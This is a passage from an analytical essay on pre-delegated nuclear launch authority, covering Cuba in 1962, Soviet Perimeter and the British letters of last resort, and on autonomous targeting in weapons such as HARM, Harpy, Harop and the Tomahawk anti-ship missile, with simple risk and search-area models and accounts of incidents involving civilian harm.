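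Feaver treats civilian control as a third goal. Pre-delegation serves it better than a system that passes command automatically down a line of officers, because the president writes the conditions and keeps the legal authority instead of handing both to the officers. This benefit disappears if the president doesn't really understand the instructions, or if the officers interpret them differently.

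Good locks on the weapons help with part of the dilemma, because they stop a thief, an allied soldier or a crew that wants to act alone. A permissive action link is a coded device that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. Kennedy ordered the first ones in 1962 for U.S. weapons assigned to NATO. By then the armed forces held most of the stockpile. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961) puts the share under civilian control at less than 10 percent.

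A coded lock on a nuclear weapon doesn't stop a person who has the code, and an officer who must act when nobody can reach the president needs the code. Feaver and Geers add that a commander with pre-delegated authority must be able to issue a launch order that every subordinate will accept as valid, so an unauthorized order from that commander would look valid too. Locks therefore reduce the number of people who could misuse a weapon from everyone who handles it to the few who can release it. Splitting the code between two officers guards against one of them going rogue, but not against a false report that both believe.

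Strict controls also tempt people to get around them. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee about a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give units more reason to invent workarounds that their superiors may not know about. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the unlock code on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, but the Air Force has denied it.

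### One commander or ten

In a simple model, giving more commanders the authority raises both the chance that one survives a first strike and the chance that one misuses the weapon. Suppose that *n* commanders hold the authority, that a first strike kills each with probability *q*, that each misuses the weapon in a given year with probability *p*, and that all these events are independent. The chance that the strike kills every commander is *qⁿ*, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *qⁿ*. The chance that nobody misuses the weapon in a year is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The table uses invented values, *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.0001.

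| Commanders | At least one survives | Misuse in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.10% |

Going from one commander to ten nearly doubles the chance that at least one survives, but makes misuse about ten times as likely. The last five commanders add only 3 percentage points to the chance of survival and double the yearly risk of misuse. That risk accumulates even in peacetime, while the extra commanders help only if an attack comes. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one misuse is about 3.9% with ten commanders, compared with 0.4% with one.

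Assuming independence overstates the chance that at least one commander survives. Commanders work at known headquarters, and an enemy that finds one can probably find the others. Suppose that one attack in ten begins with a complete list of their locations and kills all ten. Even if each commander's overall chance of survival stays at one half, the chance that at least one survives drops from 99.9% to about 90%, and adding more commanders can't raise it above 90%.

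The model also assumes that commanders misuse their authority independently, but a false warning or a broken relay station can mislead all ten on the same night. If the commanders always made the same mistake together, the yearly chance of a mistake would be 0.01%, the same as with one commander, but all ten would fire. *p* also isn't constant. If it rose to 0.01 in a year of severe crisis, ten independent commanders would have a 9.6% chance of misuse that year. Arceneaux argues that states which delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis endanger stability. In the model, one reason is that they add people who can fire when *p* is highest.

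### Cuba, 1962

The Soviet Union sent roughly a hundred tactical nuclear weapons to Cuba in 1962, along with the longer-range missiles that set off the crisis. Most were warheads for cruise missiles that could hit an invasion fleet, and a dozen were for short-range Luna rockets. General Issa Pliyev commanded the Soviet force, thousands of kilometers from Moscow, and the United States might have cut his radio links in the first hours of an invasion.

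Historians still disagree about what Pliyev was allowed to do. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Nikita Khrushchev had given Pliyev permission in person in July 1962 to use the Lunas against a landing if he lost contact with Moscow. The General Staff drafted a similar written order in September, but Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky never signed it. On October 22, hours before Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles, Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to repel an attack without using nuclear weapons. On October 27 it repeated that he could not use them without its approval. The historian Mark Kramer has argued from these messages that Pliyev had no authority to fire nuclear weapons at the height of the crisis. That seems right for the last week of October, but the evidence about his authority in the summer is mostly Gribkov's memory.

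The withdrawal worked because Moscow acted while it could still communicate with Pliyev. When communications fail, the last order received stays in force, and after October 22 that order was a prohibition. Iran's leaders, by contrast, tried to make the same change in 2026 after the firing had started. Pliyev's weapons apparently had no locks that Moscow controlled, however, so only discipline and the separate storage of the warheads would have enforced the ban in an invasion. The tactical warheads also could not have deterred an invasion, because Washington did not know they had arrived.

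Four Soviet submarines near Cuba also carried one nuclear torpedo each. On October 27, U.S. destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force one of them, B-59, to the surface. The submarine had no contact with Moscow. According to some of the crew, the exhausted captain ordered the nuclear torpedo readied, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, talked him out of it. The witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing it.

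### Perimeter and the letters of last resort

In 1985 the Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service in case a first strike killed its leaders. Most public knowledge of it comes from Soviet veterans, especially Valery Yarynich, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. In their account, the leadership must switch the system on during a crisis. If sensors then detect the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and links to the General Staff have failed, authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can launch command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

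Perimeter requires physical evidence of an attack as well as silence, which is stricter than Atlantic Command's test in the released text. A large accidental explosion could trip sensors and cut cables together, so the conditions are not fully independent. The officers in the bunker are the last check. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, the true "Dead Hand", but the leadership rejected it. Feaver told the Senate that the technology to remove people from the launch sequence has existed for decades and that every generation of strategic leaders has judged doing so foolhardy.

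One argument for Perimeter is that leaders who trust it don't have to launch on the first ambiguous radar warning, because retaliation will follow even if they wait and are killed. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, which did not reduce this benefit but meant that Perimeter could not deter American leaders.

British prime ministers give their missile submarines instructions in advance in case an attack destroys the government. On taking office, each prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the four submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. The letter stays in a safe on board. A commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government, and one of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The prime minister can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join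 an allied navy or to use the commander's own judgment. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

A British commander therefore doesn't know in peacetime whether the order is to fire, and neither does an enemy. Feaver and Geers see this as Britain's answer to how much to reveal, since an enemy knows that a letter exists but can't plan around its contents. The weakness is that a prime minister may write the letter years before anyone knows who attacked or why, whereas Eisenhower's commanders were supposed to identify the attacker and judge the scale of the attack. The fourth option leaves that judgment to the commander. The submarines also have no lock that needs a code from shore, so a crew that agreed to fire without authority could do so. The British system depends on the crew's cooperation to prevent that.

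### Present practice

The United States appears to have ended standing pre-delegation. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal authority lasted until 1992 and allowed the head of North American air defense to use low-yield weapons over the United States and Canada under severe restrictions. Submarine crews kept the technical ability to launch without an outside code until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded control devices for their missiles. General Robert Kehler, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle in July 2025 that officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning systems and faster communications had also reduced the benefits.

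Feaver and Geers are less sure, saying that nobody outside the government knows whether some form of pre-delegation survives. The Pentagon told Congress in 2024 that the president remains the sole authority for nuclear use. That is weaker evidence against pre-delegation than it looks, because Eisenhower also reserved the decision to himself and then made part of it in advance, and Johnson's 1964 denial of pre-delegation was false. Kehler's account is more persuasive because he was directly responsible for the forces and explains why the practice ended.

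There is even less public evidence about Russia. The commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty. Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the system by its nickname, the "Dead Hand", in an online taunt at President Trump in July 2025, but he did not say who staffs it now or what would activate it.

The fear that led Eisenhower to delegate has returned. Edelman warns that Russian and Chinese anti-satellite weapons, and missiles that can approach from unexpected directions, could let an attacker kill the U.S. leadership and cut its communications. He recommends regular exercises for the president's successors and fully funded airborne command posts, but no new authority for generals. In the model's terms, he wants to lower *q* instead of raising *n*. If *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a single commander's chance of surviving rises from 50% to 90% without giving anyone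 else the power to start a war.

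## Radar-hunting weapons: HARM and Harpy

Eisenhower's commanders had to establish that an attack had happened, and who was behind it, before using their advance authority. An anti-radiation weapon, which destroys radars by homing on their radio waves, only has to check whether an incoming signal matches an entry in its library. The best-known American example is HARM, the high-speed anti-radiation missile, which pilots fire at radars up to about 90 kilometers away. Israel's Harpy flies more slowly and can search for hours, so it is the closest real weapon to the munition the hypothetical commander launched at 22:00.

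### From signal to impact

An air-defense radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes from aircraft. Each echo is far weaker than the pulse, so a receiver on the aircraft can usually detect the radar before the radar can detect the aircraft. An anti-radiation weapon carries such a receiver. The receiver is passive, meaning it transmits nothing that could warn the radar crew.

The weapon's computer then compares the signal's frequency, pulse length and pulse rate with the library, which specialists compiled from known radars. A hypothetical entry might list an enemy radar that transmits between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz and sends 900 to 1,100 pulses per second. If these ranges are too narrow, the weapon won't recognize the radar when its crew switches to an unrecorded mode, but widening them can make the weapon accept other radars. The warning receivers that protect aircrews sort signals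 in a similar way. *TM 11-5841-283-34-1/NAVAIR 16-30APR39-2*, a U.S. military manual for one such receiver, describes a comparator that classes each signal as a threat or a nonthreat.

A seeker can find the radar's direction by comparing its signal at two antennas. Suppose the antennas are *d* = 5 centimeters apart and the radar's wavelength *λ* is 10 centimeters. A signal from straight ahead reaches both at the same moment. A signal from an angle *θ* to one side travels an extra *d* sin *θ* to the farther antenna, which puts the two waves out of step by 360° × *d* sin *θ* / *λ*. At 10 degrees, the extra distance is about 0.9 centimeters and the phase shift is about 31 degrees. The computer calculates the angle from the shift and steers toward the radar, repeating the measurement all the way down.

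A single bearing gives the radar's direction but not its distance. As the weapon moves, its computer can combine bearings from several points to estimate the radar's position. If the crew switches the radar off, the attack depends on that estimate. The simplest missiles then fly on with nothing to steer by. HARM stores the radar's last position, but a small bearing error causes a larger miss at longer range. If the last bearing was wrong by one degree and the radar was 20 kilometers away, the missile passes about 350 meters from it, too far for a 66-kilogram warhead to do much damage. Harpy can abandon its dive if the radar switches off and go back to searching.

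### A known radar or any radar

HARM flies for about 4.5 minutes and 55 miles (90 kilometers) between launch and impact, whereas an early Harpy can search for about 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles (500 kilometers), according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, get similar times by dividing each weapon's range by its top speed. HARM would take 4.5 minutes to cover 90 kilometers at 1,200 kilometers per hour, and Harpy would take 2.7 hours to cover 500 kilometers at 185 kilometers per hour. These times are rough because neither weapon flies at top speed all the way.

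Scharre and Horowitz argue that the longer a weapon can fly, the less the person launching it has to know about the target. A HARM fired without a specific target would probably come down before its seeker found a radar, so the pilot has to know of a particular radar before firing. Harpy can fly for longer, so its operator needs to know only the area to search and the type of target, even though its seeker may be no more sophisticated than HARM's.

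But HARM crews sometimes fire before they detect a signal, aiming at a place where they suspect a radar, so that the missile is already on its way if the radar comes on. In the 1991 Gulf War the coalition tricked Iraqi crews into switching on their radars and fired more than 500 HARMs in the first 24 hours, according to the airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth. Because the pilot has chosen a place instead of a signal, the missile works for a few minutes much like a Harpy with a very small search area.

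Israel developed Harpy in the 1980s and early 1990s. Its manufacturer, the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries, has sold versions to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) quotes a description of such weapons as designed to "hit targets that you know are there, but not exactly where". Many air-defense radars are mobile, so a photograph taken in the afternoon may be useless by night. Crews also hide by transmitting for only a few seconds, which is too short for an aircraft to locate the radar and launch a HARM, as StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) explains. With a Harpy overhead, the crew has to keep the radar off for hours or risk an attack. A radar that is off can't guide missiles, so Harpy can protect friendly aircraft without hitting anything.

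Before launch, the operator sets Harpy's route or coordinates, the area where it will loiter and the frequency bands it will search. After launch, Harpy's computer selects the radar and the moment of attack without needing human approval. Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions, while a HARM fired at a radar that a person has chosen is semi-autonomous. If the radar's signal stops, Harpy can break off its attack and return to its search pattern.

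*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists Harpy-class munitions with the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defensive systems as weapons that can select and engage targets on their own. The grouping is a little misleading because, as Scharre and Horowitz point out, crews watch the defensive systems in real time and can physically reach them to shut them down.

Harpy destroys itself if it finds no matching signal before its fuel runs out, according to Weapons Parade, an arms reference website. That is a weak source, and IAI's current brochure and product page don't cover the point. If the claim is right, the fuel supply limits how long the permission to attack can last. That limit was under three hours for the early Harpy and is about nine for a later version. A commander who wanted the permission to end sooner would need another timer on board.

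IAI's current brochure, *HARPY* (October 2025), describes the weapon as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and as "fire and forget". IAI promises longer range and more loitering time but gives no figures. On its product page, IAI says forces can launch Harpy from canisters on land or ships "without prior intelligence on the target's location". This claim goes further than the older description, in which the attacker at least knew that a radar was there.

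What an operator can change after launch is less certain. Bode and Watts report that IAI added a data link to Harpy in the early 2000s and has advertised a communication range of 200 kilometers, but they could not verify when users run the weapon autonomously and when they control it manually. The early Harpy could already fly 500 kilometers. On a mission that long, the operator would lose contact well before the search ended, even without jamming.

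### Harop and Mini Harpy

Harop, which IAI unveiled in 2009, carries a camera so that an operator can select the target. Unlike a radio seeker, the camera could show a bus parked beside a radar. According to Bode and Watts, the operator chooses the holding area, can redirect the munition in flight, inspects the target on video before approving the attack, and can abort the dive if the situation changes. After an abort, the operator can use the same Harop against another target later in its nine-hour flight, according to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022). But redirecting the munition, inspecting the target, and aborting the dive all need a working data link.

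Accounts also differ on whether Harop can home on radar signals. Naval News' *Loitering Munitions* describes the camera as a replacement for Harpy's radio seeker, while The War Zone's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* describes a weapon that can use either sensor or both. IAI may have sold more than one version. So a report that a country used Harop doesn't establish that a person chose the target.

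Mini Harpy has both a radio seeker and a camera. It weighs 45 kilograms, carries a charge of about 8 kilograms, and can fly for 120 minutes with a range of 100 kilometers, according to Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. The seeker locks on to a radar, and the operator can watch through the camera and stop the attack at any stage. IAI executive Boaz Levy said it was built for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time and that it destroys them within seconds. An operator may therefore have only a few seconds to notice the bus and abort, which makes the ability to intervene less useful. IAI showed Mini Harpy again in 2025 but has not disclosed who operates it, according to Army Recognition's *IAI's Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025).

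HARM offers no comparable choice. Lipton (2023), in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*, notes that crews generally can't recall homing munitions after firing them.

| Weapon | Time in flight | Who picks the individual target | Who can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | The pilot, in most cases | Nobody |
| Early Harpy | About 2.5 hours | The weapon | Nobody, though it breaks off if the signal stops |
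| Harop, using its camera | 6 to 9 hours, depending on the source | The operator | The operator, while the link works |
| Mini Harpy | 2 hours | The weapon, with an operator watching | The operator, while the link works |

### Reported use in combat

IAI's brochure advertises "unmatched mission success in combat" but doesn't name a battle. The most prominent recent reports concern the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), published by the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, states that India attacked air-defense radars at several places in Pakistan on the morning of May 8 and disabled a system at Lahore. It also credits loitering munitions with destroying radar and missile systems but doesn't name Harpy or Harop.

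*India's Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan* (Nautiyal, 2025), a news agency report from that day, identified the weapon as Harpy. Pakistan identified drones it had shot down as Harops, according to Quwa, a defense news site. SSPC (2025), a research group in New Delhi, noted that official sources had not confirmed which systems India used. The evidence for Harop is stronger because Pakistan could examine the drones it had shot down. India owns Harpys and could well have launched some too, but that is unconfirmed.

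Analysts also disagree about how well the weapons worked. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* argues from public data that India neutralized almost no air-defense systems relative to the number of drones it launched, and predicts that both countries will turn to long-range anti-radiation missiles. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, is more positive and says loitering munitions, along with intelligence and decoys, made India's strikes precise.

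Both could be right if the drones were mainly useful for making Pakistani crews reveal their radars or switch them off. Quwa cites a purported Pakistani military source who claimed that some Harops carried equipment to record radar signals and send them back to India. None of these reports establishes that a weapon chose which radar to attack without an operator.

### Are radars a safe target class?

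Radars seem to be among the safest targets for a weapon to attack by itself. A missile battery's radar signal is more distinctive than the shape of most military vehicles, few civilians have reason to operate such a radar, and a radar that is transmitting is clearly in use. Scharre and Horowitz also note that a weapon that targets objects poses a different level of risk to civilians than one that targets people. These are good reasons to prefer "air-defense radars" to "trucks" as a target class, but a matching signal identifies only the type of transmitter, not its owner or the people nearby. For example, Russia and Ukraine both entered their war with Soviet-designed S-300 air-defense systems, so a signal from an S-300 radar could come from either side.

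On March 24, 2003, a U.S. F-16 was about 30 miles (48 kilometers) south of Najaf, Iraq, when the radar of a U.S. Patriot air-defense battery locked on to it, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a HARM, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

An official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, which may explain the lack of casualties. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, no soldier decided to track the F-16, although its pilot did decide to fire on the radar.

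U.S. Central Command could not immediately explain the lock-on but said that everyone had "executed according to their training", which suggests that the training was part of the problem. The pilot also had reason to act fast, because a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado the day before, killing both crew members. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* describes allied pilots making frantic radio calls to get Patriot crews to break their locks. HARM worked as intended, homing on the radar the pilot had attacked. An engagement box that excluded friendly batteries might have prevented the strike, if the planners knew where the batteries were.

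The reverse mistake killed the Tornado's crew. The jet's identification transponder, which should have answered the Patriot's radio query, was not working, and the Patriot's computer classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile. According to a second report in the AI Incident Database, the British inquiry found that the computer's criteria were "very broad" because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. Whoever writes a signal library for Harpy faces the same choice. A library of every air-defense radar in the world would be less likely to miss an enemy, but it would also include the radars of friends and neutral countries.

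The pilot in the Sofia accident apparently did fire at an enemy radar. On the evening of April 28, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a HARM destroyed an empty house in a suburb of the Bulgarian capital. NATO spokesman Jamie Shea said that a jet had fired in self-defense after a Yugoslav radar locked on to it, and that the missile strayed once the radar was off, according to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* speculated that Yugoslav forces had provoked the launch near the border and then switched off the radar on purpose. That is plausible, but the radar crew could just as well have switched it off to save it.

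The analysts thought that a HARM without a signal would fly to the end of a 30-mile (48-kilometer) range. The two news reports put the house 30 and 40 miles inside Bulgaria, so a missile fired from Yugoslav airspace probably flew more than 30 miles, and the usual 55-mile figure fits better. A flight of a few minutes was enough to carry the attack into a country outside the war. This was not the only stray weapon. The British government told Parliament that NATO had admitted that five missiles from its aircraft had fallen on Bulgaria by early June (Hansard, *HL Deb 07 June 1999 vol 601 c141WA*, 1999).

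Harpy's ability to break off an attack would help in a case like Sofia. When the radar signal stops, a slow aircraft with fuel left can return to its search area, which a HARM moving at more than 1,200 kilometers per hour can't do. Newer versions of HARM use satellite navigation, and planners can store zones where the missile may or may not come down. Those limits wouldn't protect a friendly or neutral radar inside a permitted zone.

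An enemy can also supply false signals. *Shooting Down the Stealth Fighter*, by bmanalysis, describes how Yugoslav air-defense troops in the 1999 war used emission imitators, which transmit at the same frequencies as a missile battery's radar so that HARMs fly to the imitator instead. The defender thus chooses where the missile hits. Most would pick an empty field to protect their own crews and civilians. A defender who put the imitator beside homes would break the law of war, but Harpy's radio seeker can't detect buildings, so the weapon would attack anyway.

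## The Tomahawk anti-ship missile and growing search areas

Harpy searches for hours because radar crews switch their radars off, while an anti-ship missile has to search because its target moves. A destroyer traveling at 30 knots (56 kilometers per hour) can be 15 nautical miles (28 kilometers) away in any direction half an hour after a satellite detects it. In the early 1980s the U.S. Navy deployed the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which flew several hundred kilometers toward a ship's last reported position and then looked for the ship by itself. It was a relative of the land-attack Tomahawk that became famous in the 1991 Gulf War.

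### From Harpoon to Tomahawk

Harpoon, the Navy's shorter-range anti-ship missile, barely had to search because its flight was too short for the target ship to get far. In *Outlaw Shark*, retired rear admiral Jerry Holland explains that early models flew about 60 nautical miles (110 kilometers) to a point near the target's reported location, turned on a seeker and attacked.

The Navy first planned a range of 140 nautical miles for TASM. Soviet anti-ship missiles could reach 250, so the program's head, Rear Admiral Walter Locke, had the range extended to more than 300 (560 kilometers) with a more efficient engine. The longer flight gave the target more time to move, so the missile now needed a search plan. Locke modeled it on the searches scout bombers made for the Japanese fleet at the Battle of Midway in 1942. In a test in December 1976, a missile flew 175 nautical miles toward its target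 and then another 173 in a search pattern before it found the ship, 240 nautical miles from the launch point. According to Holland, no long-range anti-ship cruise missile had previously flown without a link to a controller.

Searching used up fuel, which shortened the missile's effective range. *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), an article on the naval history site Naval Gazing, puts that range at about 250 nautical miles, although the missile could fly 450. The Soviet Navy avoided much of this problem by having aircraft watch the target and send corrections to the missile in flight. American submarine doctrine ruled that out because it valued stealth.

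The crew that fired a TASM therefore made every decision before launch. It planned a route and search pattern that made the seeker likely to detect the target and unlikely to detect merchant ships. Near the target's expected position, the missile flew a winding path and listened for the target's radar before turning on its own, according to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. This was the main check on the target's identity, and it failed if the target kept its radars off. Naval Gazing mentions reports that the receiver could recognize only one radar, carried by a two-ship class of Soviet helicopter carriers.

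The TASM is hard to classify under the Pentagon's later definitions. The crew fired at a particular ship, as with a semi-autonomous weapon, but the missile's computer determined which ship it hit.

### The fear of hitting neutral ships

The Navy hoped to aim TASM with reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders. In its Outlaw Shark exercises, a headquarters in Naples combined these reports and relayed them to a submarine, in one case within six minutes of detection. But Hess and Holland write in *Before and After Outlaw Shark* that delivery typically took 20 minutes or more, and that updates came once or at most twice an hour. The sensors also missed some of the other ships near the target, so a crew could route the missile around the known merchant ships and still send it toward one that nobody had reported.

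Some naval officers doubted that anyone could use the missile safely. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985), a former Navy commander named Cuccias asked whether the country had spent millions of dollars on a weapon "that we cannot use at sea". He recalled that in 1941 the U.S. Coast Guard cutter *Northland* was looking for survivors of torpedoed ships when it came within six miles of the battle in which the Royal Navy sank the *Bismarck*. British gunners mistook the cutter for a German escort and aimed at it, then identified it at the last moment. Cuccias wanted a remotely piloted aircraft to find the target and inspect it by camera before anyone fired a Tomahawk. He admitted that this would not work if the search area held 100 targets.

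He also listed the excuses he heard from people who thought the missile didn't need such help, including that other shipping "shouldn't be there." In December 1988 an F/A-18 fired a Harpoon during an exercise off Hawaii, and the missile locked on to the *Jagvivek*, an Indian freighter that had strayed onto the range. The warhead was inert, but the impact killed a crew member, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A TASM searching a busy sea lane was a greater worry than a short-range missile fired on a military test range.

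In a 1980s simulation, 139 missiles were fired. Of these, 17 hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 presumably hit nothing. The Navy wanted 90% to hit the intended ship, but only 12% did. If the order had permitted attacks on any enemy warship, the same result would count as 50% success, which Naval Gazing considers respectable, but eight missiles would still have hit neutral ships.

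The Navy removed all its anti-ship Tomahawks from warships in 1994 and later converted them, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute. A later U.S. Naval Institute history attributes the removal to two problems: ships several hundred miles away were hard to identify, and a fast ship could travel far while a subsonic missile was on its way. The Navy had also lost its main reason to fire the missile, because the Soviet fleet was no longer a threat. By then, Hess and Holland write, better satellites had cut the delay in reports to seconds and covered neutral ships as well as hostile ones, which solved much of the information problem.

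### The area of uncertainty

Suppose a satellite fixes a ship's position exactly and nobody sees the ship again. If the ship moves at speed *v* for time *t*, it can travel at most *vt*, so it must be somewhere inside a circle with radius *vt* and area π(*vt*)². Naval planners call this the area of uncertainty. For a ship that can make 30 knots:

| Time since the sighting | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) |
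|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 3 | 28 |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 707 |
| 50 minutes | 25 | 1,960 |
| 2.5 hours | 75 | 17,700 |

Because the time is squared, a delay five times as long makes the area 25 times as large. The 50-minute row is close to what a TASM crew could expect, since a Tomahawk flying at about 500 knots takes half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles, and the report would already be about 20 minutes old at launch. An old report also removes much of the advantage of a short flight. A Harpoon fired from 60 nautical miles on the same report, at the same speed, would arrive when the report was 27 minutes old and the area was about 580 square nautical miles, compared with about 41 if the report had been fresh at launch.

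The first sighting is never exact, so planners add its error to the search radius. Cuccias's scenario began with a report that had a "circular error probable" of 100 miles, meaning there was a 50 percent chance that the ship was within 100 miles of the reported point. He set the search radius at 100 miles plus the target's speed multiplied by the delay. For a 30-knot ship and a delay of an hour and a half, the radius is 145 miles and the search area is about 66,000 square miles. The ship could still be outside this circle if it started more than 100 miles from the reported point.

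In practice the search area can be smaller. A captain who doesn't know the ship has been spotted may hold a steady course, which the missile's crew can project forward. On land, the area can shrink because vehicles mostly follow roads. A briefing published by NDIA (2005), an American defense industry association, described software that calculated where a moving land target could have gone and marked the choke points that limited its escape. But a target that expects an attack has reason to turn, so it is safer to assume that it could be anywhere in the full circle.

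### How much a missile can search

A sensor sweeps an area roughly equal to its swath width times its speed times its search time, or *WVT*. In the 1976 test, the missile searched along a path of 173 nautical miles. If its seeker could detect targets up to 10 nautical miles to each side, a figure assumed here for illustration, it swept 20 × 173 = 3,460 square nautical miles in about 21 minutes.

That is nearly five times the half-hour circle but only a fifth of the 2.5-hour circle, and the ship keeps moving during the search. In those 21 minutes the half-hour circle grows to about 2,020 square nautical miles, still less than the missile can sweep. The 2.5-hour circle grows by about 5,200, so more water is left unsearched at the end of the search than at the start. The circle grows at a rate of 2π*v*²*t*, and the missile sweeps at *WV*, here 10,000 square nautical miles per hour. The two rates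 are equal when the sighting is about 1.8 hours old, and after that the circle grows faster than one missile can search.

A missile can search more of the growing area if its seeker sweeps a wider swath or it searches for longer. Doubling either one doubles the area swept. A commander can also fire more missiles. CIMSEC (2024), a forum for naval analysts, recommends comparing a warship's area of uncertainty with the area that a whole salvo can sweep. With the assumed swath, eight missiles flying side by side would cover a front 160 nautical miles wide, slightly more than the 150-mile diameter of the 2.5-hour circle. But if the missiles couldn't communicate with one another, they might hit eight different ships.

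Long endurance and a good seeker don't help the missile unless the engagement box grows too. Suppose the order confines the missile to the half-hour circle, but the missile arrives after 2.5 hours. If the ship is equally likely to be anywhere it could have reached by then, there is only a 4% chance that it is still inside the box. An armed force that has paid for long endurance and wide sensors will therefore want larger boxes, especially when jamming stops it from getting newer reports.

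### More bystanders, more false targets

A larger box also contains more things that are not targets. Suppose a box on land holds 5 military vehicles and 200 civilian ones. A munition's seeker recognizes 90% of the military vehicles and misidentifies 1% of the civilian vehicles as military. On average, it produces 4.5 correct candidates and 2 false ones. The commander then doubles the box, which adds 200 civilian vehicles and no military ones.

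| Box | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct candidates | False candidates | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 200 | 4.5 | 2 | 31% |
| Doubled | 5 | 400 | 4.5 | 4 | 47% |

The seeker's error rate is unchanged but now applies to twice as many civilian vehicles, so engineers would have to halve it, to 0.5%, to get back to two false candidates. A maker's claim that a seeker is 99% accurate on civilian vehicles is therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't know how many of them are in the search area.

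The commander may still have a decent reason to double the box if the sighting is old. Suppose there is an even chance that all five military vehicles have driven into the added half. If they have, a munition searching the original box can only attack a civilian vehicle or nothing. Counting both possibilities, a single munition that attacks one candidate at random would hit a civilian vehicle more than half the time in the original box and somewhat less than half the time in the doubled one. The larger box can therefore be the less bad choice for one munition. With enough munitions to attack every candidate, though, the doubled box puts four civilian vehicles at risk instead of two. Searching the original box after a fresh sighting would be better than searching either box on old information.

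### When the harm estimate goes out of date

Old information affects both the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage, which the proportionality judgment compares. Suppose a report places an enemy destroyer 20 nautical miles from a ferry. If the ships head toward each other, the destroyer at 30 knots and the ferry at 20, they meet after 24 minutes. A TASM fired from 250 nautical miles away, when the report is already 20 minutes old, would arrive 50 minutes after the sighting. The staff could not rule out that the two ships would be side by side when it arrived.

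In a hypothetical example, the staff might estimate that a missile arriving at the moment of the sighting would have an 80% chance of hitting the destroyer and a 1% chance of hitting the ferry. If a hit on the ferry would kill 100 people, the expected toll is one death. For a missile arriving 50 minutes later, the chances might be 40% and 5%. The expected toll rises to five deaths, while the chance of gaining any military advantage halves. The number of expected civilian deaths per expected hit on the destroyer is therefore ten times as high.

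A careful commander knows at launch that the report will become outdated and should use the second set of figures. But those figures average over everything the ferry might do. If the ferry turns toward the destroyer, someone with current information would probably call off the attack, but the TASM crew had no current information and no way to recall the missile.

The same objection applies to the hypothetical radar order, because the staff's information is six hours old by the time the window closes. With a longer window or a larger box, more might have changed. Treaty proposals to limit an attack's duration and area are partly a response to this problem.

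### Missiles that look again

If a missile can examine the scene when it arrives, the age of the original report matters less, and modern anti-ship missiles can examine more than TASM could. According to *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons testing office (DOT&E), Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) flies to an initial point, then uses its own sensors to locate and identify the target ship and steer to a chosen part of it. It has a radio-frequency sensor and an infrared sensor. The infrared sensor can detect a ship that has turned its radars off, a step that defeated TASM's check.

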